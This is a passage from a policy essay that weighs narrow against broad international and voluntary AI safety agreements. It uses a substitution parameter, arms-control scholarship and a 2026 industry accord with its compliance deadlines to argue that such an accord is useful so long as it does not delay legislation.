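Nobody knows λ for any AI agreement. No one has documented a developer keeping its training compute low to avoid a legal duty, which may be because none has done so or because outsiders couldn't tell. The naval, nuclear and chip cases show that parties sometimes shift to work that a limit doesn't cover, but not how often. λ also depends on both how much work moves and how dangerous that work is in its new place. Both will change as developers get more out of inference and smaller models, so a value measured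 in 2026 might be badly wrong by 2028.

The formula is still useful for finding a break-even point. Suppose that signing a narrow agreement has a drawback, such as delaying a wider one, equivalent to 6 units of risk. The agreement is worth signing if 30(1 − λ) is more than 6, which means that λ must be below 0.8. Negotiators may be able to agree that it is, even if their guesses range from 0.2 to 0.7. If their guesses range from 0.5 to 1.2, they should either find out more before signing or widen the agreement.

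An agreement can also help its parties learn λ. If it limits training compute, it can require companies to report the compute they use for inference without limiting that use. If inference compute rose after the limit took effect by more than the growth in customers would explain, that would be evidence of substitution.

### The case for starting narrow

Supporters of narrow agreements start from what governments can accept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons programme to detect cheating, but what inspectors see can also help a rival, for instance by showing where the weapons are and how to destroy them. If detecting cheating requires more transparency than a government can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both sides would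 prefer one.

A narrow agreement can avoid this problem by limiting something that outsiders can check without learning much else. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Limiting the warheads inside the missiles would have required closer inspection. Similarly, the United States and China might let inspectors count chips long before letting them read training code, since a rival could learn from the code how to build the model.

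The easiest activity to check may not be the most dangerous one. Coe and Vaynman's argument explains why governments would choose to count chips, but it doesn't show that counting chips addresses the main risk. A government that refuses wide inspections today might accept them later if better devices can check training runs without exposing the code. That possibility favours a narrow agreement with a set date for widening it.

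Supporters also value the trained inspectors, agreed ways of counting and relationships between officials that even a modest agreement creates. The parties to the Montreal Protocol already had a working treaty when they added the chemicals that had replaced those it first covered, though adding them took almost ten years. The Accord could leave something similar inside companies. The National Law Review describes it mainly as a possible model for legislation, because requirements for controls, independent tests and board oversight may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Companies that had run such a system for two years would also find it harder to tell Congress that it was impossible.

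### The case against

Critics reply that parties agree to narrow texts readily because the texts require so little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply with most treaties most of the time, but many treaties are shallow, so the high rate of compliance doesn't show that the treaties changed much. Deeper agreements give states more to gain from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. A good record under a shallow agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same parties would comply with a deep one.

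Before signing the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators, and by mid-November both had announced agreements with some. They may need to do little more to meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor. The same deadline could require a real change from a signatory that had no outside evaluator. Even if all six companies meet every deadline and the White House can report full compliance, readers will not know whether the Accord reduced any risk. Each company could show how much it has changed by publishing a list of the controls it has added since 28 September.

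In the formula, a shallow agreement has a small a. If the fraction removed is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the net reduction at λ = 0.4 is 1.8 units instead of 18, but the agreement may still get as much public credit as a large one. The danger is false assurance, where legislators turn to something else because they believe that companies have dealt with the problem. Marcus reads the Accord this way and paraphrases its first point as "We agree not to be regulated."

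The greatest drawback of a narrow agreement may be the time it takes. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett warns that current options for controlling AI may disappear. Counting chips works only while a dangerous model takes thousands of them to train, and better training methods keep lowering that number. If governments spend two years on a narrow agreement, they could therefore lose the chance to make a wide one that they could check, and a later review clause would not restore that chance.

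Some evidence suggests that wider support already exists. On 21 September, eight days before the Accord, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, AFP reported. But the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them. The call covered a wide set of duties but lacked the support of the two countries that matter most, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

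### When each side is right

The disagreement is largely about what would happen without a narrow agreement. If two governments would sign nothing except a limit on training, that limit is better than waiting, provided λ is clearly below the break-even point. If they were within a few months of a treaty that also covered inference and internal use, the limit would be a poor choice. Negotiators who want a quick signing have reason to exaggerate how hard a wider treaty would be to reach, and those who want a wider text have reason to exaggerate how close it was. A drafter should therefore ask which government refused which clause, and why.

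Supporters of a narrow agreement have the better argument when the covered activity causes most of the harm and the alternatives are much more expensive. A ban on training very large models might meet both conditions for a few years if matching them with smaller models and heavy inference stayed costly. The supporters' case is also stronger if the agreement sets a fixed date for widening its scope, and if someone outside the companies can see what happens in the activities it doesn't cover.

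Critics of a narrow agreement are right when the parties promise only what they already do, or when the same staff can do the same work under another name the next day. A pause on "deployment-focused" training fails in this way if the company can rename the run. Critics are also right about an agreement that works if widening it would take longer than the better options will remain available. With compute requirements falling threefold a year, five years is too long to wait for the first review, though it could be acceptable for a subject that changes slowly, such as who may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

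By these tests, the Accord is worth having as long as it does not take the place of a law. It requires little, so it probably removes little risk, but it also gives companies almost no reason to move their work. Its coverage of training is a better starting point than most earlier voluntary texts offered. Almost all of the harm it could do would come from Congress treating it as a reason to delay legislation.

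The administration's task force could reduce that drawback. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestones. In it, the task force could name the companies that missed a date, describe what each one changed, and recommend which of the four points Congress should make law and for whom.
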